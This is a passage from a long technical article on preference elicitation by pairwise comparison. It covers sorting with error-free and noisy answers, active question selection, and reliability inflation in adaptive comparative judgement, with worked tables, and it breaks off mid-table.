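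Answers can fail to fit a set of scores only where they form a loop, such as the two routes between M and J. Seven answers in a line from A to H fit some set of scores perfectly, whatever the rater's real preferences are. If a researcher asks about each pair at most once and the answers connect all n items, the number of independent checks is the number of answers minus (n − 1). For fifty items, 49 answers leave no checks, and the 500 allowed by Kinnear and colleagues' rule of thumb leave 451.

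Jiang and colleagues split the misfit from a least-squares fit into a local part, which comes from cycles of three items, and a global part, which appears only around longer loops. If nearly all the misfit is local, the order of similar items is doubtful but the broad order can be trusted. They imagine gourmets who disagree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. If the global part is large, even the order of items far apart in the ranking is doubtful.

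Jiang and colleagues stress that such cycles need not be errors. If the preferences really cycle, collecting more answers makes the misfit clearer but doesn't reduce it. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives the three items equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that she is indifferent. Lee and Chen's model can represent her cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) also extends the Bradley-Terry model to such preferences, using the theory behind Jiang and colleagues' split.

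Fitting scores works much better than chaining for Tversky's employer. When his eight applicants ran from A, the least bright but most experienced, to H, the brightest but least experienced, chaining got 21 of the 28 pairs wrong. Suppose a researcher asks about all 28 pairs and fits Bradley-Terry scores. G and H tie for first place with six wins each, followed by F, E, D and C, and A and B tie for last. This ranking gets all 21 pairs that aren't neighbours right. But it reverses five of the seven choices between neighbours and ties the other two, so the scores don't show that he goes by experience when two applicants are about equally bright.

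## Choosing which pairs to ask

That fit used the employer's answers on all 28 pairs. A researcher who can't ask about every pair has to choose which ones to ask about, and can pick each one based on the answers so far, which is called active selection.

### Sorting with error-free answers

Eight items have 40,320 possible orders. Each question divides the orders that are still possible into two groups, and the answer rules out one group, in the worst case the smaller one. Fifteen questions can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders, so no method can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 16.

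Merge sort never needs more than 17. It builds short sorted lists and merges them into longer ones, each time comparing the top remaining items of two lists. Here it is for eight items that start in a jumbled order:

| Stage | Pairs asked | Sorted lists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make pairs | C–F, A–H, D–G, B–E | CF, AH, DG, BE |
| Merge into fours | C–A, C–H, F–H; D–B, D–E, G–E | ACFH, BDEG |
| Merge into one list | A–B, C–B, C–D, F–D, F–E, F–G, H–G | ABCDEFGH |

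The 17 questions include all seven pairs of neighbours, which no chain could have filled. The other ten questions only helped identify which items were neighbours. Transitivity fills the remaining 11 cells.

A merge finishes early if one list runs out. If the two lists of four had been ABCD and EFGH, the last merge would have taken four questions instead of seven. Merge sort takes an average of 15.7 questions over all 40,320 orders. Inserting the items one at a time, using binary search to place each one, also takes at most 17. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a more complicated method in 1959 that never needs more than 16.

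The saving grows with the number of items:

| Items | All pairs | Fewest that any method can guarantee | Merge sort, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 16 | 17 |
| 15 | 105 | at least 41 | 45 |
| 50 | 1,225 | at least 215 | 237 |

In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), Jang, Chang and colleagues had two technicians rank fifty brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled the image. A standard sorting program chose each pair and asked the technician only for comparisons they hadn't already made. The technicians answered 206 and 211 questions. They also compared all 1,225 pairs, which took the more experienced technician 25 minutes, compared with 11 for the sort. The sort saved proportionally less time than questions because this technician spent 3.2 seconds on each pair in the sort but only 1.2 seconds when comparing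 all 1,225.

The two technicians' rankings agreed slightly better after sorting than after comparing every pair, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.71. This is encouraging, but there were only two raters, and they could agree on a wrong ranking. Ties may also have raised the correlation after sorting, because the technicians could answer "no difference" and the sorting program leaves tied images in their starting order. If both sorts started from the same order, every shared tie would have made the rankings look more alike.

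### When each repeat can bring a different answer

A single wrong answer in the merge sort makes the ranking wrong, and with a constant error rate of 20%, all 17 answers are right only about 2% of the time.

One remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. To get the whole ranking right at least 95% of the time, the researcher would have to ask each of the 17 questions 17 times, for a total of 289. A rule that needs fewer questions, which Gu and Xu (2023) analyse in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, is to keep asking about a pair until one item is far enough ahead. At a 20% error rate, each answer shifts the odds by a factor of four, so a lead of five answers gives odds of 1,024 to 1. Reaching that lead takes an average of 8.3 questions per pair, or at most 141 on average for the whole sort, and the ranking is then right 98% of the time. About a third of the pairs need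 only five questions, which leaves more for pairs with mixed answers.

Longer lists need more repeats per question, because more answers have to be right. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) shows that careful design avoids most of these extra repeats. Sorting N items with a probability of failure of at most Q requires a number of questions proportional to N log(N/Q), and the paper gives a method that achieves this. Sorting without errors takes a number proportional to N log N, so for a fixed Q, errors multiply the number of questions by a constant.

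Inserting each item with a search that can backtrack makes it possible to correct a wrong answer. In the earlier example, one wrong answer about A and E left A in fifth place, between E and F, and no later question rechecked it. A backtracking search would compare A with E again before placing A there, and would probably move A up.

Gu and Xu worked out the constant. For a large number of items n and an error rate p, the best possible method needs about n log₂ n questions multiplied by

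1/I(p) + 1/[(1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)]

Here I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, in bits. An error-free answer carries one bit, and an answer with a 20% error rate carries only 0.28. The left-hand term accounts for the comparisons needed to find the order, and the right-hand term for those needed to confirm every pair of neighbours, where a mistake is hardest to detect. The multiplier is 2.28 at an error rate of 10%, and 4.43 at 20%.

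All of this assumes that each repeat brings a new, independent error, which is doubtful when the same person answers every time.

### When the rater repeats her mistakes

When errors are persistent, researchers can't find mistakes about neighbouring items, so they can at best limit how far items end up from their proper places.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, assuming that errors on different pairs are independent. They prove two things about it, both of which hold with high probability when there are many items:

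- The displacements of all the items, measured in positions, add up to at most a constant times n.
- No item is displaced by more than a constant times log n.

The number of wrong cells never exceeds the total displacement, so it also grows at most in proportion to n. The table has n(n−1)/2 cells, so the share that are wrong shrinks towards zero as items are added. If a researcher instead asked about every pair and left the answers uncorrected, 20% of the cells would be wrong however many items there were. Braverman and Mossel also show that a number of questions proportional to n log n is enough, so most cells can still be inferred.

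The guarantee is of little use for small tables. At an error rate of 20%, the constant in their proof allows an average displacement of about 100 positions, so the bound excludes no ordering of a list of fifty. The actual displacement is probably much smaller, but the theorem provides no estimate of it. Their algorithm is also too slow for practical use, since its running time is a power of n whose exponent rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%. Gu and Xu mention a later algorithm with a similar guarantee that runs in time proportional to n log n if the error rate is below 1/16.

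*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* uses transitivity to check a doubtful answer. To decide between x and y, the researcher asks the rater to compare each of them with several other items. An item z counts as a vote for x if the rater puts x over z and z over y, as a vote for y if she puts y over z and z over x, and otherwise as no vote. Suppose that x is truly better and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. An item that lies between x and y then gives a correct vote 64% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time. An item above or below both is equally likely to give a vote for either, so it adds noise but no bias.

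Each vote takes two questions, and close items have few or no other items between them, so the paper's algorithm skips an item when it can't find enough voters.

### Picking the most valuable question

A sorting method follows a fixed plan. Instead, the researcher can score every possible question before each step and ask the one with the highest score.

Suppose error-free answers have produced two sorted lists, PQRS and WXYZ, and the 16 cells between them are empty. There are 70 ways to interleave the lists, and we take them to be equally likely. The table compares four of the questions that the researcher might ask next:

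| Question | Chance of the likelier answer | Information, in bits | Cells filled, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or W | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| Q or X | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| Q or Y | 76% | 0.80 | 5.2 |
| P or Z | 99% | 0.11 | 1.2 |

The 6 is the number of cells that either answer fills. For example, if the rater prefers Q to X, then P and Q both beat X, Y and Z.

"P or W" and "Q or X" tie if the researcher picks the most uncertain pair, since both are even bets. They also tie on expected information, because any answer to either question would rule out 35 of the 70 orders. "Q or X" fills more cells, leaving ten empty instead of 12, so it is the better choice if the researcher can ask only one more question. But it doesn't guarantee an earlier finish, because merging two lists of four can take seven questions whatever the researcher asks first.

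The expected number of filled cells depends heavily on the probabilities of the answers. In 69 of the 70 orders, P beats Z, which fills only that cell. In the remaining order, Z beats P, which fills all 16 cells. If the researcher assumed that each answer was equally likely, "P or Z" would appear to fill 8.5 cells on average and would look like the best question, when it is the worst. A wrong answer to this kind of question also causes the most errors, as when "H over A" joined two lists and made every cell between them wrong.

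When raters make errors, the answer that is hardest to predict is not always the most informative. Suppose a researcher knows that A and B have equal scores in a Bradley-Terry model. The rater's answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so a researcher who chooses pairs by uncertainty will ask about A and B, perhaps repeatedly, and learn nothing. Now suppose that C either beats D 90% of the time or loses to it 90% of the time, and the researcher has no idea which. That answer is just as unpredictable, but it gives 0.53 bits of information about which item is better.

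The expected information from asking about a pair is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew the true scores. For A and B this is 1 − 1 = 0, and for C and D it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If every pair has the same error rate, the subtracted term is the same for every pair, so the pair whose order is most in doubt is also the most informative. When close items are harder to compare, as they usually are for people, the pair most in doubt may not be the most informative.

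### Deciding between two search engines

Carterette and colleagues wanted to know which of two search engines had ranked the pages for a query better, so they valued a question by how much it would help them decide. They scored each engine by the share of the assessor's preferences that its ranking matched. If both engines put page A above page B, the assessor's preference between A and B raises or lowers both scores equally, so only preferences on pairs the engines order differently can affect which engine scores higher.

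The utility of asking about A and B is

P(A over B) × gain(A over B) + P(B over A) × gain(B over A)

The gain from an answer is the value of its own cell plus the value of the cells it fills by transitivity. The formula counts only inferred cells that involve A or B, so it misses some that pair an item above A with an item below B. The probabilities start at one half, and Carterette and colleagues suggest updating them with a simple score model as answers come in.

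As an example, suppose one engine ranks four pages K, L, M, N and the other ranks them N, K, L, M. They disagree on three of the six pairs, all involving N. The assessor first prefers L to N, which puts the first engine ahead by one. If each useful cell counts as 1, the candidates for the next question include:

- K against N fills a useful cell whichever way she answers, so its utility is 1.
- K against L fills one only if she prefers K, because K over N then follows. Its utility is 0.5.
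- K against M can't fill any, so its utility is 0.

The researcher asks about K and N, and the assessor prefers K. The first engine now leads by two with only one useful cell left, so it must win and the researcher can stop asking. If the assessor had preferred N, the engines would have been level, and the researcher would have had to ask about M and N to decide between them.

For longer lists, the stopping rule likewise counts every unanswered pair in favor of the engine that is behind, and stops the comparisons if that engine still couldn't catch up. The rule doesn't check whether these assumed answers are consistent with one another, so it sometimes requires more comparisons than necessary, but it never stops too early if the answers so far are right.

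For 15 pages, which form 105 pairs, inference alone reduced the number of questions to about 40. Both transitivity and the "Bad" button contributed to this reduction. Assessors grading pages one at a time rated about a fifth of them bad, and the researchers assumed that every other page beats a bad one, so one press of the button could settle many pairs. Using transitivity alone would take at least 41 questions in the worst case, and a typical sorting method would take up to 45. Choosing questions by utility and stopping early then reduced the average to about 15.

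A researcher who stops after 15 questions knows which engine did better on that query, but most of the comparison table may still be empty. Carterette and colleagues point out that someone who needs all the judgements to train a ranking algorithm may not want to stop.

### Finding the best item or the top few

Looking for the best item also makes most of the table unnecessary. In a knockout tournament, each comparison eliminates one item, so eight items need seven questions. The runner-up must have lost to the winner directly, because an item that lost to anything else has at least two items above it. The winner beat three items on the way, and two more questions find the best of those. The same reasoning gives the third item and so on:

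| Goal | Eight items, at most | Fifty items, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Best item | 7 | 49 |
| Best two, in order | 9 | 54 |
| Best five, in order | 15 | 69 |
| Full order, by merge sort | 17 | 237 |

Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, recommend concentrating on the top few results when judging search results, because those are the ones people see. They use ordinary grades to narrow the field, then comparisons to order the best five. Grades alone often leave too many candidates. For the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?", judges had given 55 passages the top grade, though one listed a wide range of foods and another mentioned only red meat and egg yolks. A knockout tournament with no judging errors would find the best five of the 55 in at most 74 questions, whereas comparing every pair would take 1,485. Clarke and colleagues tried a tournament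 with dedicated assessors and a version for crowd workers.

Errors are a problem for a plain knockout because the best item has to win every round. At an error rate of 20%, the best item wins a tournament of eight items 51% of the time and a tournament of 64 only 26% of the time. Feige and colleagues suggest comparing each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. This keeps the total number of comparisons down because about half of all pairings are in the first round, and the repeats come later, when fewer items are left.

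For eight items, this takes at most 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 questions. The best item wins 68% of the time with eight items and 63% of the time with 64. The total is always less than three questions per item. Multiplying the number of games in every round by a large enough constant makes the winner as reliable as the researcher likes. Finding the best item therefore takes a number of questions proportional to N log(1/Q), without the extra factor of log N that a full sort requires.

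Some partial goals take more questions. Feige and colleagues prove that finding the Kth best item takes a number of questions proportional to N log(m/Q), where m is the smaller of K and N − K. Items near the top of the list have a small m, so they take fewer questions to find. For the middle item, m is N/2, so finding it with noisy answers takes as many questions as sorting the whole list, up to a constant factor.

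### When the items have known positions

A researcher who knows something about the items can fill cells that transitivity can't. Suppose cups of coffee differ only in sugar, and a rater prefers whichever cup is closer to her ideal amount. If she prefers 3 grams to 5, her ideal must be below 4 grams. So she also prefers 4 grams to 6 and 5 grams to 7, although neither preference follows from her answer by transitivity.

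*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* extends this to items with known positions in a space of d dimensions, such as sweetness and strength. The rater has an unknown ideal point and ranks the items by their distance from it. Each pair of items has a boundary halfway between them, and the rater's answer shows which side her ideal point lies on. Together, the answers confine the point to a small region. If the boundary for a new pair doesn't cross that region, the researcher already knows the answer and fills in the cell. Otherwise, the researcher asks the rater.

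The method saves many questions because the assumption rules out almost every order. Eight items on a line allow at most 29 rankings, one more than the number of pairs, so five questions are enough to pick one out. In two dimensions, eight items allow at most 351. Fifty items on a line allow at most 1,226 rankings, so 11 questions can replace the 215 or more that an unrestricted sort requires. In general, the number of possible rankings grows like n²ᵈ, and the average number of questions grows in proportion to d log n.

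Active selection is essential because random questions are likely to miss the last boundaries around the ideal point, which separate rankings that differ in a single pair. For eight items in two dimensions, a random half of the 28 pairs would identify the ranking at most 24% of the time. Some arrangements of items can require n − 1 questions with any method, even in two dimensions, so the paper's results are averages.

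The paper tested an error-tolerant version of the algorithm on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were to one another. For each sound, the algorithm ranked the other 99 by similarity, using comparisons derived from the judgements. With the sounds positioned in three dimensions, it requested 18.5% of the comparisons, and its ranking contradicted 29% of the human comparisons. With two dimensions, it requested 14.5% and contradicted 31%.

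Most of those contradictions come from assuming that the sounds' positions are known. Ranking the sounds purely by their distances contradicted 21% of the comparisons in three dimensions and 23% in two, even before the algorithm left any out. The researchers had also worked out the positions from the full set of similarity judgements. A project that started without positions would first have to collect judgements to estimate them.

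### How much a score model saves

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) prove in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* that knowing a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model is true helps little, even though it also rules out many possible tables.

Their own method assumes neither scores nor transitivity. It ranks items by their average win rate, the chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the other items. In each round, the researcher compares every item not yet placed in a group with a random opponent, then updates the item's estimated win rate and margin of error. Once the margins show which group an item belongs to, such as the top five, the researcher stops drawing opponents for it. This happens early for clear winners and losers, so the remaining questions go to items near the boundary between groups.

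The number of questions that an item needs is roughly proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between its win rate and that of the nearest item across the boundary. If fifty items have evenly spaced win rates and the goal is the top five, adding up these terms gives about one sixteenth of the corresponding figure for randomly chosen pairs. (The comparison leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.)

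Heckel and colleagues show that if no choice probability comes close to 0 or 1, even a method that is told the exact form of the score model can improve on theirs by at most a logarithmic factor. But if raters are almost always right, methods based on sorting can find the best item with a number of questions proportional to n log n. The win-rate method needs a number proportional to n² log n, because it keeps asking about pairs that transitivity would have filled.

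Sorting with 20% errors also takes only n log n questions, although none of its choice probabilities is close to 0 or 1, because Feige and colleagues assume that the rater gets even the closest pairs right 80% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model where the best of fifty evenly spaced items beats the worst 75% of the time, each item beats the next only 50.6% of the time. Using only direct comparisons of two neighbouring items, a researcher would have to ask about them more than 20,000 times to have a 95% chance of ordering them correctly. Under such a model, a full ranking takes too many questions with or without the scores, and it makes more sense to look for the top few or to sort the items into broad groups.

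A logarithmic factor can matter in practice, since the natural logarithm of fifty is about 4, and the theorem also allows large constants. Simulations compare methods more directly. Heckel and colleagues simulated the search for the best of ten items, comparing their method with two that have guarantees under the Bradley-Terry model. They used narrower margins of error than their proof requires, which reduced the number of questions. Their method needed fewer questions than the other two, except when the largest choice probability was very close to 1, when it needed more.

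They then replaced some of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers, so that the model no longer held exactly. Even with small departures from the model, the two competing methods needed many more questions and often chose the wrong item, while the win-rate method remained reliable.

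## How the choice of pairs changes the result, and how to check it

Sorting requires fewer questions because it skips every pair whose order already follows from earlier answers. Only answers about these skipped pairs could complete a cycle, so a researcher who sorts never finds out whether the rater would have contradicted herself.

### Designs in which no cycle can appear

In the merge sort of eight items, the rater preferred A to H at the first stage. She then compared C and A, and preferred A. Those two answers didn't settle the order of C and H, so she compared them too. If she had preferred C to A, "C over H" would have followed by transitivity, and the sort would have skipped that comparison. The sort includes the comparison of C and H only when neither answer can create a cycle.

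The same is true of every question in a merge sort. It always compares the best remaining items of two lists, and no chain of earlier answers leads from either item to the other. Even a rater who tosses a coin for every answer will therefore produce a table without cycles, so the absence of cycles is no evidence that a rater is consistent.

Seventeen random pairs would reveal more inconsistency than the 17 that merge sort asks. They contain about 12 complete triples on average, and someone answering by coin toss would produce cycles in about three of them. Random pairs lose this advantage when answers are sparse. Among fifty items, 75 random questions contain only about four complete triples out of a possible 19,600.

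Sempere's tool also uses merge sort, and *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* presents the absence of cycles as an advantage. The user can still contradict herself about how much more she values one item than another, but contradictions within one session don't show how much her estimates vary over time. Answers about the same items in an earlier version of the tool were fairly different from the later ones and contradicted each other less, so Sempere suggests repeating the questions at different times.

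García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira (2025), in *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making*, rule out contradictions about sizes as well. Their method is a knockout tournament, which takes m − 1 questions for m items. In each match, the person names the better item and places blank cards between the two to show how much better it is. The difference is the number of cards plus one. A colleague of theirs compared four films:

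| Comparison | Difference | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Back to the Future* over *The Matrix* | 2 | her answer |
| *The Batman* over *Rocky* | 1 | her answer |
| *Back to the Future* over *The Batman* | 4 | her answer |
| *Back to the Future* over *Rocky* | 5 | 4 + 1 |
| *The Matrix* over *The Batman* | 2 | 4 − 2 |
| *The Matrix* over *Rocky* | 3 | 5 − 2 |

Transitivity supports only the first of the three inferred rows. The other two depend on the number of cards, because she never compared *The Matrix* with either film. If she had placed five cards below *Back to the Future* instead of one, the method would have ranked *The Matrix* last.

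García-Zamora and colleagues prove that the finished table is always consistent, meaning that the differences add up along every chain. This holds even for random answers, because the method infers every missing cell through the tournament's winner. Three answers are just enough to place four films relative to one another, so none is left to test the result. The paper presents this guaranteed consistency as an advantage over methods that have to repair inconsistent tables. It does spare the researcher the repair, but it doesn't show that the rater would have answered a longer questionnaire consistently.

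### Close pairs exaggerate disagreement

Researchers also judge their data by how often two raters disagree. Sorting makes the data look worse than they are by this measure, because it requires comparing every pair of items next to each other in the ranking, which are the hardest pairs, and skips most of the easy ones.

Take the earlier rater who errs on 30% of neighbouring pairs, on 10% of pairs two steps apart, and never on the rest. Suppose that two such raters both answer the 17 questions from the merge sort. On average, they would disagree this often:

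| Pairs | Neighbours | Two steps apart | Further apart | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 asked | 7 | 5 | 5 | 23% |
| 11 inferred | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2% |
| All 28 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 14% |

A researcher who took 23% as typical of the whole table would overstate the disagreement by more than half. She would also overstate how often a single rater changes their mind if she estimated it by repeating the comparisons that were asked.

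### The dispute over adaptive comparative judgement

In school assessment, matching close items had a more serious effect because it made the results look too good. Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) is a way of grading students' work in which software picks pairs of similar quality. A group at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed it between 2004 and 2010. Kimbell (2021) gives its history from the developers' side in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*.

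In the main trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of design work from 17 schools. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The software paired the portfolios at random in the first round. In the next three rounds, it matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it chose portfolios whose provisional scores differed by about 0.67 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that the higher-scoring one had odds of about 2 to 1 of winning. Kimbell justifies this by transitivity, arguing that when a chain of answers already makes a result very probable, the software can ask about a closer pair instead.

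Researchers in this field report a statistic called scale separation reliability (SSR), which they read as the share of the variation in the scores that reflects real differences:

SSR = 1 − (typical error of a score)² / (standard deviation of the scores)²

In the trial, the standard deviation was almost 3 and the typical error was about 0.67, so the SSR was 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported an SSR of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

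*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this statistic substantially. The simulations produced values above 0.8 even from random data with no real differences to measure.

Suppose that all the essays are equally good and one of them wins its first four comparisons by luck. It then wins eight of the next 16, as expected by chance. If its opponents had been chosen at random, 12 wins out of 20 against average essays would bring its score down to about 0.4 above average. But the software has matched it with other early winners, whose provisional scores are also high, so winning half the time against them keeps its score high. The early losers likewise stay at the bottom, and the scores remain spread out, which raises the SSR.

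Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation in real data. They used 150 English essays from the national examinations that pupils in England take at 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, the essays averaged about 500 words, and separate groups of examiners judged adaptive pairs and random pairs. For a subset of the essays, examiners also compared every pair:

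| Pairs | SSR |
|---|---|
| Adaptive, as reported by the software | 0.97 |
| Every pair in a subset | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.70 |

They later revised the last two figures slightly, to 0.84 and 0.72. With an SSR of 0.97, an estimated 3% of the variation in scores is due to error, compared with 18% for an SSR of 0.82. The corrected figure is still higher than the one for random pairs, so adaptive selection may have brought some real gain. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one.

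Digital Assess, the company that runs ACJ, found a similar problem when two teams of judges ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' results correlated at only 0.64. If both teams had measured the same quality with that reliability, the correlation should have been about 0.95. The teams may have valued different things in the essays, which wouldn't show up in the SSR either. Two mathematics studies found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87, much closer to the SSR of about 0.9.

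Kimbell accepts that the original software inflated the SSR under some conditions, chiefly in early rounds and with inexpert judges. He reports that Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who worked on the problem in 2018, recommended pairing items further apart and running more rounds before trusting the SSR, with at least 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5 or 12 for a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5 seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile when random pairs give a secure result only a little more slowly.

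A rough calculation helps to answer him. ACJ's designers measure the information in a comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better item wins:

| Gap between the two items | Better item wins | Information, compared with an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 66% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 28% |

If the true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs give on average 50% of the information that an evenly matched pair would. Pairing items 1.5 apart would then save about a sixth of the questions, while pairing items 2.5 apart would need more questions than random pairing. With a standard deviation of 6.6, which Rangel-Smith and Lynch associate with expert judges, random pairs average only 17%, and adaptive pairing saves a great deal. The savings are probably smaller in practice, because the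 software chooses pairs using provisional scores and the real gaps vary. Kimbell suggests adjusting the degree of adaptivity instead of switching it on or off. The software's current owner adopted the recommendations, and RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the results as now "genuinely reliable", though this is a company's claim about its own product.

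Another response is to keep the close pairs and correct the scores. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated 100 items over 20 rounds and tried four ways of pulling extreme scores towards the middle. All four reduced the bias substantially with random pairs, but only one did so with Swiss pairing. That one uses an item's estimated chance of beating all the others. The most common correction depends instead on an item's share of wins, which Swiss pairing keeps bringing towards one half, even for the best items, so the correction almost disappears where it is needed.

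Hamilton and Tawn also propose a bootstrap, which estimates the bias from repeated simulations. They found that it removed most of the bias whichever correction they started from. They regret that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, has stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of worries about reliability.

Inflated scores put the predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so the inferred preferences seem more certain than they are. Collecting more comparisons reduces the problem. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per item, although the figure depends partly on the number of items and how much they differ. For fifty items, that would mean comparing 1,025 of the 1,225 pairs, which leaves little to infer.

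### Fixed pairs and shuffled items

Fixing the pairs in advance avoids this inflation, but it can still leave cells that no amount of data will fill. In the earlier line A, E, B, F, C, G, D, H, suppose that the rater picks the better item of each linked pair 80% of the time, however far apart the two items are. Even if a researcher repeats each of the seven questions a million times, she'll learn only that A, B, C and D each win 80% of their comparisons, which fits any order of those four equally well.

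Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) prove in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* that if a large share of the items are never compared with one another, some tables are impossible to recover even with unlimited answers about every asked pair. This holds under both a constant error rate and strong stochastic transitivity. Under a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model, by contrast, it's enough that the asked pairs connect all the items, because score differences add up along a chain.

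The negative result concerns the worst case, in which the items occupy the least helpful places in the layout. A researcher can make that unlikely by drawing up the layout first and then assigning items to it at random. Each item's opponents are then a random sample of the others, so its share of wins indicates its place in the order. Pananjady and colleagues show that, if every item appears in d comparisons, the average error of a method based on these shares is at most proportional to 1/√d. Going from ten comparisons per item to forty halves this bound. In a line, where no item has more than two comparisons, random assignment alone doesn't make the error shrink as items are added.

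Shuffling is easy, but in many projects people's habits determine which items are compared. Pananjady and colleagues mention films, which people compare mostly within a genre. A comedy's share of wins against other comedies is weak evidence of how it would do against a drama. Adaptive pairing has the same drawback. It deliberately gives the best items the strongest opponents, so a researcher can't rank items simply by their share of wins.

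### Half the pairs in a study of paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* used a cautious budget, asking experts about 612 of the 1,225 pairs in each set to keep the chains short. The experts spent seven hours on ratings and about 108 on comparisons, so asking about every pair would have taken roughly another 108 hours.

Short connections require far fewer questions. With a random half of the pairs, the chance that at least two of the fifty paintings lack a direct or two-step connection to each other is less than one in a thousand. With 500 random pairs, it is still only about 11%.

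The main argument for 612 pairs was therefore a separate test of how well half the answers reproduce the full ranking. The researchers had no complete set of expert answers, so they used those of an AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which compared all 1,225 pairs. They turned the answers into Elo scores, using the chess rating method that adjusts both players' scores after every game. They then recalculated the scores from random subsets of the pairs. With 612 pairs, the rank correlation with the scores from all the pairs was 0.986.

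Even that high a figure means that about 5% of pairs, or roughly 60 of the 1,225, change order. It also measures agreement with the model's own complete answers, half of which are the answers in the subset. People may be less consistent than the model or inconsistent in different ways. When the model scored the paintings one at a time, its scores correlated at only 0.504 with those derived from the experts' judgements. The test therefore gives some idea of how Elo scores behave with half the data, but doesn't show that 612 pairs are enough for these experts.

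If the asked pairs are a random sample of the table, a researcher can run a better test without asking new questions. She hides some of the rater's answers, fills those cells from the remaining answers, and counts how many of the filled cells match the hidden answers.

### Checking inferred cells directly

After a sort, hidden answers are a poor test because the asked pairs are unusually close. The researcher has to ask about some cells that she has already filled. A workable procedure is:

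1. Draw a random sample of the inferred cells, without favouring the doubtful ones.
2. Ask the rater about those pairs, with the left-right order random and other questions in between.
3. Repeat some questions from the sort and some of the checks.
4. Compare how often the checks contradict the inferred cells with how often the rater reverses her own answers.

The painting study put at least ten other pairs between a question and its repeat.

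Finding no contradictions in a small sample is only weak evidence that they are rare. If the true rate of contradictions is x, the chance of finding none in 20 checks is (1 − x)²⁰. This falls to 5% when x is 13.9%, so 20 checks without a contradiction put the upper limit on the rate at about 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 checks without a contradiction, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. Even that many checks can miss a rater's steady bias, such as a preference for longer essays, because it need not produce contradictions.

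When contradictions do turn up, the direct answer may be the wrong one. Suppose that the rater errs on a share e of direct answers, that a share w of the inferred cells are wrong, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The contradiction rate c is then

c = e + w(1 − 2e)

The repeated questions provide an estimate of e, the share of her answers that are wrong, as in Birnbaum's model. If she reverses 18% of her answers, e is 10%. If the checks contradict 26% of the inferred cells, then w, the share of those cells that are wrong, is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.8, or 20%. If the checks contradicted only 18%, the same as her reversal rate, w would be 10%, and the inferred cells would be as reliable as her direct answers.

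A small excess of contradictions over reversals doesn't show that her preferences are intransitive. A transitive rater with a constant 20% error rate reverses 32% of her answers when asked again and contradicts 36% of the comparisons inferred from two answers. In small samples, chance can also produce an excess. If the two rates were equal and 20 checks and 20 repeats produced five discrepancies in total, at least four would be among the checks about one time in six.

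The repeats must also be about as difficult as the checks. Inferred pairs are mostly easy, and a rater who often changes her mind about items ranked close together may never do so about distant ones. Comparing her contradictions on distant pairs with her reversals on close pairs could hide real intransitivity, so some of the checks themselves need repeating.

The pattern of contradictions helps to identify their cause. If nearly all of them involve one item, the sort has probably put it in the wrong place, as when one mistaken answer left A fifth in the list. The researcher can insert that item again. Tversky's employer, asked only about neighbours, would instead contradict every inferred cell, and would repeat his answers if asked again about the links and the checks. In that case, more questions would only confirm that the chain doesn't predict his choices.

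### Dividing 28 questions

For eight items, 28 questions are enough to ask about every pair once, or the researcher can divide them as follows:

| Part | Questions | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | 17 at most | A full table with 11 inferred cells, but no evidence of consistency |
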